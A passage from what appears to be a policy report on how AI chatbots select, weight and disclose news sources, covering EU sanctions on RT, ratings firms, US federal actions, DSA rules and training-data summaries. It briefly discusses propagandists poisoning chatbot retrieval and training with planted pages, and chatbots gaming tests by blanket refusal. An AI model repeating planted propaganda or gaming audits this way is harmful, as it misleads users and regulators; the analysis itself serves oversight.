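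Courts have since interpreted the ban broadly. In *A2B Connect and Others v Council* (2025), as summarised by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, three internet providers complained that they would have to filter all traffic to find the banned outlets' material, whoever had posted it. The General Court dismissed their case in March 2025. On 2 July 2026, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled in a case involving three people in Germany who had put RT videos on a free, donation-funded website. According to the court's *The prohibition on broadcasting content from the channel Russia Today applies also* (2026), the ban covers anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making the content available. Global Sanctions' *European Court of Justice interprets ‘operator’ in Russia Reg 833 broadcast prohibition* (2026) notes that this interpretation departs from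 the European Commission's own guidance. The court did not consider whether a chatbot that summarises an RT article is broadcasting it, but a developer would be unwise to assume that it is not.

The main danger of an official list is that politicians will add journalists they dislike. China already requires developers to screen training data by the state's political standards. Defenders can reply that the EU's process limits this danger, because the Council must present evidence about each outlet and renew the measures regularly, and outlets can challenge them in court. RT France got a ruling in under five months. Few small publishers could afford such a case, though, which is a reason to keep official lists short.

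American law leaves much less room for an official list. The First Amendment generally forbids the government from punishing speech for its viewpoint. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials also may not coerce private companies into suppressing disfavoured speech. A US agency could still publish what it knows about who runs a website, but it would probably lose in court if it threatened developers who kept using that website's lawful articles.

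### Private raters

Private raters can judge accuracy without giving officials a say over the press, and nobody has to follow their ratings. They also cover far more outlets than the EU's ban does. FIRE (2026), a free-speech group that represents NewsGuard in court, calls the ratings "quintessential journalistic activity" and says the Constitution protects them.

Critics object that a low rating can cost an outlet its income without a hearing. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote in November 2024 that NewsGuard had led "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, NewsGuard replies that its criteria are public and apolitical, and that outlets across the political spectrum have complained about low scores. Sarah Rogers, a US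 under secretary of state, has made a similar charge against GDI, which used to publish "disinformation risk ratings" of news sites. She accused it of using taxpayers' money to encourage the "blacklisting of American speech and press" (Sahara Reporters, 2025).

Outsiders would need to examine a large sample of a rater's ratings to judge whether it is fair, because complaints from both left and right don't prove that it is. With 35,000 ratings, NewsGuard is certain to have made some mistakes. If one in a hundred were wrong, 350 publishers would have a legitimate grievance, and a developer who applied the ratings automatically would spread each mistake to every user.

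Competition between raters is a partial answer. A developer could buy several sets of ratings and, where they disagree, label the source instead of excluding it. A law that named one official rater would remove the protection that competing ratings provide and give a private company official authority to judge sources.

### US federal action since 2025

The US government has treated much of this work as censorship. In May 2025 the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records on its methods, its communications and every outlet it had rated since 2018. NewsGuard produced more than 41,000 pages before suing. The FTC says that it was investigating collusion in digital advertising and that NewsGuard mischaracterised Ferguson's remarks (Foretek, 2026, *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation*).

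The FTC dropped its demand for NewsGuard's documents in April 2026, after settling with the advertising groups Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The three groups may no longer direct advertisers' money according to an outlet's "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the advertiser explicitly asks. Omnicom, a fourth group, had accepted much the same condition to complete a merger. *A First Amendment Win*, from the think tank R Street Institute, describes the FTC's retreat as a victory. NewsGuard thinks the settlement made things worse, which is a reasonable view, because losing the largest advertising agencies as customers could hurt it more than handing over documents.

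Media Matters, a left-leaning group that had criticised advertising on X, did better in court. In August 2025 a judge found that the group would probably prove the FTC had acted with "retaliatory animus", as MediaPost's *FTC Media Matters Probe Likely Violates 1st Amendment, Judge Says* reports.

In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions for foreigners responsible for censoring speech in the United States. He had some real grievances. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the State Department objected to foreign officials who exceeded their authority by demanding that American platforms moderate content worldwide.

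The department also used the policy against people who held no public office. In December 2025, after the European Commission fined X about $140 million for breaking transparency rules, Rubio barred five Europeans from the United States. They included Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner; Clare Melford, who leads GDI; and the two leaders of HateAid, a German charity for victims of online abuse. The HateAid leaders told Fortune (2025) that the ban was "an act of repression". The same month, the department told consular officers to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fact-checking, content moderation or similar jobs.

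An association of researchers challenged the policy in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Marco Rubio, et al* (2026). In July 2026 a judge of the US District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy, finding that it probably burdened protected speech because of the viewpoint expressed. Some of the association's foreign members had already narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public.

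| Federal action | Date | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| State Department closes its office against foreign information manipulation | April 2025 | Closed |
| FTC demands NewsGuard's records | 20 May 2025 | Withdrawn 16 April 2026; NewsGuard has appealed against a judge's refusal to grant an injunction |
| FTC demands Media Matters' records | May 2025 | Blocked since August 2025; an appeals court kept the block in October 2025 |
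| Visa restrictions over "censorship" | 28 May 2025; five people barred 23 December 2025 | Policy suspended 14 July 2026; lawsuit continues |
| Limits on advertising agencies' use of ratings | Three more agencies settled in April 2026 | Permanent |
| Neutrality rules for buying AI | 11 December 2025 | In force; lapse 11 December 2027 unless extended |

Regulators outside the United States who plan to rely on private raters should take this history into account. The best-known raters sell to American companies, travel to the United States, or both, so an unfriendly US administration can make their work harder even when it loses in court.

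### Developers' own judgement

Developers can correct a mistake within hours and know better than anyone how their systems use a source. They may also have a constitutional right to choose their sources. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it decides which posts to carry. Courts have not settled how far this reasoning protects a developer's choice of sources for a chatbot.

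The drawback of letting developers decide is that a few companies would make largely invisible decisions for more than a billion users. An outlet might never learn that a developer had dropped it. A company's owner can also be capricious. In April 2023 Twitter labelled NPR "state-affiliated", the same label it gave RT, although NPR is an independent American broadcaster that gets little of its money from the government. NPR stopped posting on Twitter in response.

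Supporters of discretion reply that dissatisfied users can switch to another chatbot, but this works only if users can see the difference. Everybody on Twitter could see NPR's label, but users can't tell from a chatbot's answer that its developer removed a source from the training data.

The US government has begun to influence developers' choices through what it buys. An executive order of July 2025 set two principles for language models in federal use. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued by the director of the White House budget office, tells agencies how to apply them. Under "truth-seeking", models must put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers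 unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to put these principles into their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) sent instructions to its own buyers in May. National security systems are exempt. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract.

Neither principle forbids developers from evaluating sources, and the first gives them a good reason to warn users about a data void. The second poses more risk for developers, because someone who considers NewsGuard partisan could object to a model that relies on its scores. Publishing the source policy would be a sensible precaution, because there is an exception for judgements that users can readily see. Agencies may also ask vendors what they changed to comply with foreign regulations, so a developer that blocks RT to satisfy EU law might have to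 tell its American customers.

The rules may have little effect in practice. Hickok (2026) criticises them for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

### Published criteria and appeals

Under this approach, reviewers would publish their criteria and the evidence for each decision, notify the outlet, and let it appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. The Journalism Trust Initiative, started by Reporters Without Borders, already does something similar. Outlets disclose their ownership, funding and editorial procedures against a common standard, and outside auditors check them. This is attractive because people who disagree about politics can still check whether an outlet names its owner or corrects its errors.

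Propagandists can also read the criteria, and a covert site could add a corrections page and invented staff biographies within an afternoon. But an appeal would expose it to questions that are harder to answer falsely, such as who pays for the servers. RT France could not document its independence even with lawyers and a state budget, and the operators of the Pravda network would presumably not want to appear at an appeal.

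A bigger worry is that honest small outlets may go uncertified because they lack the time for an audit or need to protect their staff. An exiled newspaper, for example, might have good reason to hide its reporters' names from the government it fled. Reviewers could examine such details in confidence, and nobody should treat a missing certificate as proof that an outlet is unreliable.

Appeals also take weeks, and a fabricated story can do damage within a day, so developers would still need to be free to demote a suspicious page immediately, provided they review the decision by a fixed deadline.

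Each decider has a different weakness in the difficult cases. A government might list a rival's public broadcaster as unreliable for its funding alone. A rater that scores whole sites cannot separate a true report about a decree from a false one about a battle. A developer's automatic filter is most likely to exclude the exiled newspaper, as Tilde's topic filter may have done. Published criteria would let the broadcaster and the newspaper contest those errors, but would not help with the report about the decree, because how to treat it depends on the user's question, which only the chatbot can respond to.

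### Censorship, or a gift to the best-funded propagandist?

Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the State Department's counter-disinformation office "an un-American assault on free speech" when Rubio closed it. In the committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025), he objected to using public money to silence Americans. His concern has force even for people who don't share his politics. If officials fund a rater, and advertisers and then developers adopt its scores, a lawful outlet can lose its income and audience without anyone proving anything in court. Official views are also sometimes wrong, and the first people to notice may be writing for sites with poor ratings.

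Those who favour source rules answer that a chatbot has to choose sources, because it bases a single answer on a handful of pages. If nobody evaluates those pages, the chatbot will favour outlets that publish most, rank highest and charge nothing. State outlets have an advantage in all three. RT France told the court that its Moscow parent bought its programmes whatever their content, so it needed neither subscribers nor advertisers. Independent newspapers depend on subscribers and advertisers, so many have closed their sites to AI crawlers. Having no source rules therefore favours governments with large propaganda budgets, even if no one intends it.

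The second argument shows that no neutral default exists, but it does not justify removing sources. Developers could instead pay for independent reporting or label sources. The censorship objection is strongest when developers secretly exclude a site for its opinions, and much weaker when they label the site with its owner's name, which adds information and leaves the article available.

### Duties that need little agreement about truth

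Labelling who owns a source requires the least agreement. People who disagree about the war in Ukraine can agree that the Russian state funds RT, and company records, budgets and court findings can settle most disputes about ownership. The label should distinguish funding from editorial control, which Twitter failed to do when it labelled NPR "state-affiliated media". A duty to attribute claims requires only slightly more agreement. "Russia's defence ministry says it has taken Volnoye" is accurate if the ministry said so, whether or not Russia has taken the village.

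Rules could also require developers to disclose when a source is under sanctions, which anybody can look up, and to count thirty copies of one article as a single report. The second rule requires judging what counts as a copy, but not whether the article is right. Notice and a right of appeal would also concern only procedure.

In the RT France case, the judges doubted that a warning banner would do much against a rolling news channel. But they had to consider whether banners could stop war propaganda, which is harder than telling readers who is speaking. Readers may also be less likely to miss a source named within the sentence than a banner, but researchers should test this before a regulator relies on it.

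Rating sources for accuracy and excluding them require far more agreement. A legislature could reasonably leave accuracy scores to competing raters and require the exclusion only of outlets that a court has had the chance to examine.

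## Could developers be made to show how much weight each source gets?

A developer who has judged a source still has to decide how much weight to give it. A chatbot could correctly label every article from a Russian state agency and still draw on the agency more than on any newspaper. Developers set these weights twice, when they mix the training data and when they design the chatbot's web search. They could document both, but records of a search would explain a particular answer far better than records of training.

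### Weight in training

Models don't read every document exactly once. Developers often repeat text they consider good, such as encyclopedia articles, and use only part of a large web crawl. A source's effective share of training therefore depends on how many tokens it supplies and how many times the model reads them:

effective share = (the source's tokens × its repetitions) ÷ (the sum of tokens × repetitions over all sources)

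Suppose a developer has 1 billion tokens from one source and 99 billion from all others, and uses the first source four times in training and the rest once. The first source makes up 1% of the raw text, but training uses 4 billion tokens from it out of 103 billion in total, so its effective share is about 3.9%.

OpenAI published source weights in its 2020 paper on GPT-3. Wikipedia made up about 0.6% of the available tokens but 3% of the training mix, because OpenAI trained the model on it more than three times. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, the company withheld all details of how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety.

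Even with a complete table of shares, a regulator could not tell how much a source influenced a particular answer, because a source with a small overall share can dominate one subject. If the source in the example supplied 600,000 of the 1 million tokens about a small town, and its text was used four times in training, it would account for 2.4 million of 2.8 million tokens, or 86% of the training text about the town. A table of shares by domain would also count reposted state media text under the sites that copied it.

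Two sources with the same share can also have different effects. Text that comes late in training influences models more, and Graf and colleagues found that teaching a model to follow instructions removed most of the slant they had planted. Anthropic researchers published a method in 2023 for estimating which training documents affected an answer most, but the estimates are approximate, and producing them for every answer would cost far too much. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) therefore go slightly too far in *Between search and platform*, a peer-reviewed article on ChatGPT's legal status, when they write that nobody can attribute a trained model's knowledge to specific sources any longer.

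Disclosing each source's share of the training data would be most informative for languages with little text. State media supplied 8.3% of the Turkmen pages that Li and colleagues examined. If a developer's quality filter favoured edited news and the developer used each of those pages four times, their share would rise to about 27%, assuming pages of equal length. A regulator who saw that figure would have good reason to question the developer, even without knowing which of the model's answers the pages had affected.

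### Weight in a web search

When someone asks a chatbot whether Russia has taken Volnoye, the model first decides whether to search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a figure of 46% for the share of ChatGPT queries that use search. If the model searches, it rewrites the question as one or more search queries, and the wording of those queries can bias the results before they are ranked. For example, "Russian defence ministry Volnoye captured" favours pages that repeat the ministry's announcement.

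The search index scores pages and returns them in order. The chatbot selects a few, extracts passages and gives them to the model, which writes the answer and attaches links to some of the pages. Software can record much of this:

| Step | What a log can record | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the question | The question and every query sent | Why the model chose those words |
| Ranking | The results in order, with any scores the index supplies | How the index calculated the scores |
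| Selection | The pages opened and the passages given to the model | Why the model passed over other pages |
| Citation | The links shown and the sentences they support | How far each passage shaped the wording |

The operator may not have all of this information. OpenAI says ChatGPT search uses outside search providers as well as content that partners supply directly. OpenAI can log the results it receives from a provider but may not know why the provider ranked them in that order. A duty to explain rankings would therefore have to cover the provider too, or require OpenAI to obtain the explanation under its contract with the provider.

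A rule would also have to specify which step it measures. A chatbot might find a state agency's pages in its search results for 1,000 questions, read them for 400 and cite them for 100. If the rule counted only citations, the company could improve its figure by showing fewer links, which would leave readers worse off. The difference matters in practice because GDI found that Claude sometimes searched without citing sources. The number of times the model received text from a source is probably the best single measure.

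A source's influence is much easier to measure in retrieval than in training, because an auditor can remove one page from the results, run the question again and compare the answers. If the answer changes from "yes" to "nobody has confirmed this", the page influenced the answer. The auditor would need to run each version several times, since a chatbot can give contradictory answers even when nothing has changed.

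Search logs also contain people's questions, which may reveal their illnesses or political opinions. A company could avoid much of the privacy problem by keeping full logs only for test questions and publishing totals for the rest.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine in EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, is the strongest existing legal basis for examining source weights. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing had been in the category before. The Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* gives ChatGPT 159.1 million users, a figure that comes from OpenAI. According to PYMNTS, an OpenAI spokesperson had earlier confirmed that the company's EU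 figures count only people who use ChatGPT to search.

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that searches "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format", so a written answer can count as a search result (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). OpenAI has not publicly disputed this, and told PYMNTS that ChatGPT search "operates as a search service under the DSA" (*ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*).

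Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess the systemic risks that arise from the service's design, algorithms and use, including risks to elections, public security and media pluralism. The law firm Slaughter and May says the company must repeat the assessment every year and before it introduces any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks it finds.

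Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that this assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. They point to a recital, part of the law's explanatory preamble, according to which companies should consider how their algorithms amplify information. The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections support this view. In them, the Commission advises designated services to base AI-generated election information on reliable sources as far as possible, although the guidelines do not bind companies.

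Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the company's expense. Article 40 lets the Commission and Ireland's media regulator demand data and explanations of how the algorithms work. It also gives researchers access under conditions that depend on the kind of data. The civil society group AlgorithmWatch is using Article 40 to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, draw readers away from news sites.

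None of these articles explicitly requires OpenAI to calculate source weights, let alone publish them. OpenAI could describe its search in general terms and conclude that the risk from planted text is small. The Commission could then demand the underlying data and challenge the conclusion, but it would have to know which data to request.

Reports differ on when the duties begin. Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026) gives the end of November, and PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the end of December. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". A November deadline would leave only three months, so that date is probably a mistake.

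The public will wait longer to see any results. The first platforms under these rules published their risk assessments and audits in November 2024, about 15 months after their duties began. On the same timetable, OpenAI's reports would appear around April 2028.

Enforcement is slow too. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for assessing its risks poorly. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) puts a typical investigation at 18 to 24 months. A fine can reach 6% of a company's worldwide revenue, which gives OpenAI a strong reason to prepare. But a penalty for a failure in early 2027 might not come until 2029.

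The designation also covers only one company's chatbot. Google's AI Overviews fall under the existing designation of Google Search, and the Commission is investigating Grok as part of X. Claude and Mistral's Vibe are not on the Commission's list, so neither Anthropic nor Mistral has to assess the risk from planted text under these articles.

### Answers given without a search

ChatGPT answers many questions from what the model learned in training, and it is unclear how far the DSA covers those answers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives an example based on Politico's reporting. The law should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply when the same person discusses with it whom to vote for. The Commission has not yet published the text of its decision, which might settle the point.

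Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system", which Article 34 would require OpenAI to assess along with the search function. They also mention that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking and not its messaging, a precedent that could favour OpenAI. The legal scholar Joan Barata objected before the designation that only some of ChatGPT's features are "strictly" search. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*, Barata wanted the law to distinguish tools that help people search from those that write elaborate answers.

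Lorente and Gardhouse go further than Vermeulen and Lemoine and argue that a model without web access does the same job as a search engine, because it answers open-ended questions from a compressed version of much of the internet. This reasonably describes how people use the model, but it is a strained reading of the law because the model does not search any websites while it answers.

The related-system argument is stronger, because the same model writes answers with and without search. A recital in the EU's AI Act describes chatbots that add search results to their "existing knowledge" and produce a single output from both. If the model learned a false account of a war in training, that account can affect how it interprets the search results. OpenAI could hardly assess the risks of answers that use search without considering the model.

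A narrow interpretation would also give OpenAI an incentive to make ChatGPT search less often, even where a search would have turned up a correction, because fewer answers would then come under scrutiny.

### The older rule on ranking criteria

The EU's 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation already requires search engines to publish the main criteria that determine their rankings and the relative importance of each. It has no user threshold, so it could apply to much smaller services than ChatGPT.

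There is a good case that the P2B Regulation covers chatbots with web search, since its definition of a search engine is nearly the same as the DSA's. *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (Göhsl, 2026) explains that the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant digital companies, also relies on this definition. Search Engine Journal reports that a July 2026 decision opens Google's search data to chatbots that can search the web, provided they fit the Digital Markets Act's definition. It would be inconsistent to treat a chatbot as a search engine when giving it access to Google's data but not when deciding whether its rankings must be explained.

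PPC Land writes that a search engine designated under the DSA must disclose its ranking parameters. That is doubtful, because Article 27, which covers those parameters, applies to online platforms, and the Commission deliberately classified ChatGPT as a search engine instead. The 2019 regulation is a firmer basis for requiring disclosure, but it may soon be repealed.

The Commission has proposed repealing the P2B Regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands object. In their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*, they accept removing the parts that overlap with other laws but warn that a full repeal would open loopholes. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position on the package. Negotiations with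 the European Parliament still lay ahead, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so the regulation still applied in early December 2026.

The rule has modest practical value for detecting planted text. A company can comply by saying that relevance matters most, followed by freshness and a site's reputation, which doesn't show how often its chatbot reads TASS. The rule would help more if lawmakers also required companies to explain how their chatbots rewrite questions and select pages, steps that ordinary search engines did not perform when the EU wrote it.

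### Would disclosure help manipulators?

Search companies have long argued that publishing their ranking methods would show spammers what to imitate. Disclosing how chatbots weigh sources could create the same problem. Lorente and Gardhouse cite growing evidence that website owners already design pages to appear in ChatGPT's answers. If a company announced that its chatbot accepts a claim once three domains have reported it, a propagandist would register three domains and publish the claim on each.

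A disclosure helps propagandists more if they can copy what it describes. A new propaganda site can imitate a newspaper's layout, but it can't acquire Reuters' record of accurate reporting. A list of highly weighted sources would be more useful for choosing targets, since it might lead a propagandist to a trusted but poorly supervised site where anyone can submit an article. The doubtful Zelensky story on Radio Prima's website shows that this is a realistic worry.

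Keeping source weights secret protects retrieval less than companies may suggest, because anyone can ask a chatbot a thousand questions, note which sites it cites and publish new pages to see what changes. A propagandist can do this within days. Experimenting with training is much slower, because the effect of a planted page would appear only in a later model, if at all. Companies therefore have a better case for keeping training filters secret than for hiding which sites a chatbot cites.

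The 2019 regulation contains a sensible compromise. Search engines do not have to reveal their algorithms, or any information that would with reasonable certainty let someone deceive consumers by manipulating the results. A similar exception for chatbots should require the company to explain to a regulator how disclosure would enable such deception. Otherwise the company could use the exception to withhold almost anything.

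Disclosure could also expose trade secrets. Developers spend heavily on finding out which mixture of data produces the best model, and a competitor who knew exactly how often each source was repeated could copy the result for nothing. The public summary that the AI Act requires leaves out the mixture. Citation totals deserve less protection, since a competitor could collect similar figures by questioning the chatbot. Companies may also want to hide what they pay partners for content, but they could disclose that a partner's articles rank higher without revealing the price.

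### Who should see what

These risks are a reason to give different people different amounts of information. A workable division might be:

| Who has access | What they could see | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Ranking criteria; yearly totals of pages read and cited, by type of source and language | Propagandists can read it too |
| Vetted researchers | Samples of search logs without personal data; training shares by subject and language | Slow applications; disputes over confidentiality |
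| Auditors and regulators | The exact training mix; weights for individual domains; full logs of test questions | Outsiders must trust their judgement |

Public totals would be enough to reveal the kind of difference that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found in Latvia, where chatbots cited hostile-state sources far more often in Russian than in Latvian. The company could publish the totals a few months late so that propagandists couldn't use them to check whether their latest pages had worked. But late figures would be useless during an election campaign, so regulators would need current ones.

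Vetted researchers can ask questions that a regulator hasn't thought of. Under the DSA, they must show that their project concerns systemic risks in the EU, and the company can object that sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. So far, the process has not worked smoothly. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025 and that researchers had withdrawn six of them.

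Unvetted researchers have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on the service. That works reasonably well for a social network, where anybody can read a post, but it offers little for a chatbot, because almost every answer appears only to the person who asked. Lawmakers could write into the rules a permission to send large numbers of automated test questions, which would be more useful.

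Auditors can see the most sensitive data, but the company chooses and pays them. An auditor who wants to keep a client may accept a vague explanation. Regulators don't have that conflict of interest, though they may lack engineers who can interpret a training mix. As a remedy, auditors could give regulators the raw results along with their conclusions, and researchers could repeat some of the tests.

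### Testing the answers instead

A regulator could set standards for what chatbots tell people instead of requiring developers to disclose source weights. Companies could then keep their methods secret and choose how to meet the standards. The standards would also cover answers based on training, which source weights do little to explain.

The audit by Greene and Shapiro showed that software can do such testing at scale. With colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, they also used the method to test models' answers about who could vote in the 2026 American elections, and where and when. Every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English.

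A regulator should therefore set its standard separately for each language. A single average across languages in the Latvian study would have hidden how much worse the Russian-language answers were. The regulator should also cover languages spoken by large minorities, even those without official status, such as Russian in Latvia.

Rules should limit how often a chatbot states a known falsehood as fact, and require companies to explain high citation rates. A maximum citation rate would be a mistake, because it would discourage companies from letting a chatbot name a state source even when it reports that source's announcement accurately.

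No single limit suits every kind of question, because the audits recorded far higher failure rates on data voids than on ordinary questions about the war. A regulator could test several chatbots on each kind of question, then choose a limit that at least one of them already meets. This would show that the standard is possible to meet, but it might be too lenient if every chatbot does badly.

The number of questions matters as much as the limit. Suppose the regulator wants to be 95% confident that a chatbot's failure rate is below 5%. With 59 separate questions, the chatbot would have to get every one right, and a chatbot with a true failure rate of 2% would pass only about 30% of the time. With 500 questions, the regulator could allow up to 16 failures. A chatbot with a 2% failure rate would then pass about 97% of the time, and one with a 5% failure rate would pass less than 5% of the time.

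These calculations assume that the questions are independent, so 500 versions of the same ten rumours would not be enough. Testing all 24 official EU languages with 500 questions each would take 12,000 questions, twice as many as Greene and Shapiro used. A regulator could manage that, particularly since software does most of the testing, but people would still have to check a sample of its verdicts in each language.

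### Public or secret questions

If a regulator published its questions in advance, companies could prepare for those questions and change nothing else. After Microsoft responded to NPR, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for the failed queries, which shows how little such narrow preparation might achieve. But if the questions are secret, companies and the public can't easily judge whether the test was fair, which was one of the complaints about NewsGuard.

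The regulator could publish the method and scoring rules beforehand, keep the questions secret until the test is over and then release them with the answers. Each round would need new questions. The chatbot's operator would still receive the questions during the test, but the regulator could make them harder to recognise by sending them from ordinary accounts over several weeks, mixed with harmless questions.

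The test also needs new questions because propaganda changes. A chatbot that passed in January might have no information about a story invented in March. Before an election, a regulator could run a smaller weekly test on current rumours. This test would have too few questions to justify a fine, so the regulator could use it as a warning system instead.

### When each measure has a different winner

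In the audit by Greene and Shapiro, a different chatbot did best on each measure. A regulator who wanted one overall score would have to decide how much each measure counts, and that decision could determine the winner. The following failure rates are invented:

| Chatbot | Cites state sites | Leaves claims uncorrected | Agrees with false claims | Average, equal weights | Average, agreement counts double | Average, citations count triple |
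|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 12% | 9% | 7.0% | 7.5% | **4.2%** |
| B | 6% | 1% | 8% | **5.0%** | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| C | 5% | 11% | 3% | 6.3% | **5.5%** | 5.8% |

Each chatbot comes first under one of the three formulas. A company would lobby for the formula that favours its product, and the public would have trouble telling whether a better score meant better answers.

Separate standards avoid this. If a chatbot failed for leaving more than 10% of claims uncorrected, chatbots A and C would both fail, whatever their averages, and their developers would know what to fix. The regulator could publish the citation figures beside this result without setting a limit on them.

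Companies could still meet separate standards in unhelpful ways. For example, a chatbot that refused every question about Ukraine would never agree with a false claim about the country. Tests should therefore include true stories that only a few outlets have covered, and count a refusal or an unjustified denial as a failure. Otherwise a company's safest strategy would be to make its chatbot useless on the subjects where people most need answers.

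An output test can help a regulator decide where to look for the cause of a failure, but it can't identify the cause. The regulator could repeat the failed question with web search switched off. If the model still makes the false claim, it either learned the claim in training or made it up, and a search log won't help. If the claim disappears, the regulator could demand the log for that one answer, find the page the claim came from and check which other answers used the same page.

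## What do rules on disclosing training data reveal?

If a chatbot repeats a false claim with web search switched off, an investigator needs to know what text the developer trained the model on. The European Union and California both require developers to publish a description of their training data, but the descriptions published so far are too general to show whether the data included a particular propaganda site. Some developers have left out details that the rules require, but the rules also have gaps.

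### The EU form, field by field

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. They must write the summary on the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) and publish it by the time the model goes on the EU market. The requirement also applies to free and open-source models.

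| Part of the form | What the developer must disclose | What the developer may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Overall size | One of three ranges for each type of data (for text, the highest is "more than 10 trillion tokens"); languages; latest collection date | The share of each source or language |
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large dataset | The names of smaller datasets |
| Private datasets | Whether it has licences from rights holders; the names of other private datasets if they are already publicly known | Which publishers it pays |
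| Its own crawling | The crawlers' names, purpose and behaviour; dates; kinds of site; the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Smaller domains; individual pages |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with the model or data from its other products | How much it used |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated text for training | The text itself |
| Processing | How it respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content | Its other filters, such as those for quality |

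A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. For a developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. The Russian text that Tilde kept for TildeOpen totaled 77.5 billion tokens, so such a developer could leave a dataset of that size unnamed.

Small and medium-sized firms have a lighter duty for crawled sites. They list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

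The form does not require the exact mix of sources, so it reveals almost nothing about how they are weighted. It also leaves out text that a chatbot retrieves while answering, unless the model learns from that text, so the summaries are no use against retrieval poisoning. The Commission acknowledges in a footnote that retrieved text may significantly influence answers, but it made disclosing that text voluntary because the article mentions only training.

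These choices make more sense given that the form is mainly for copyright holders. A newspaper that wants to enforce its copyright needs to know whether a developer used its site, but not how the site affected the model's answers. The Commission also lists wider aims, including scientific research and the right to receive and impart information. A researcher looking for propaganda therefore has a legitimate interest in the summaries, even though none of the fields was designed to detect it.

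The think tank Open Future had campaigned for these wider aims. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it welcomes them but complains that the Commission replaced the precise figures it had proposed with broad ranges.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a non-compliant developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

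### What developers have published

The large developers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published one. In January, Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were working on understanding the requirements, while Mistral did not respond, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

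Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which grades the summaries. With Gahntz, they broke the form down into 242 checks. An evaluator scores each check 1, 0.5 or 0 and weights the score by the check's importance, and a second person verifies the scores. Each summary gets one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it).

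By early December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, including a few by Chinese developers, and had graded 64 of them. Here are some of the grades:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
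| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

The Lab could not find summaries for another 46 models that it thinks need one, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. It calls this list preliminary. Some of these models may not need a separate summary, since related models can share one if their summaries would be identical.

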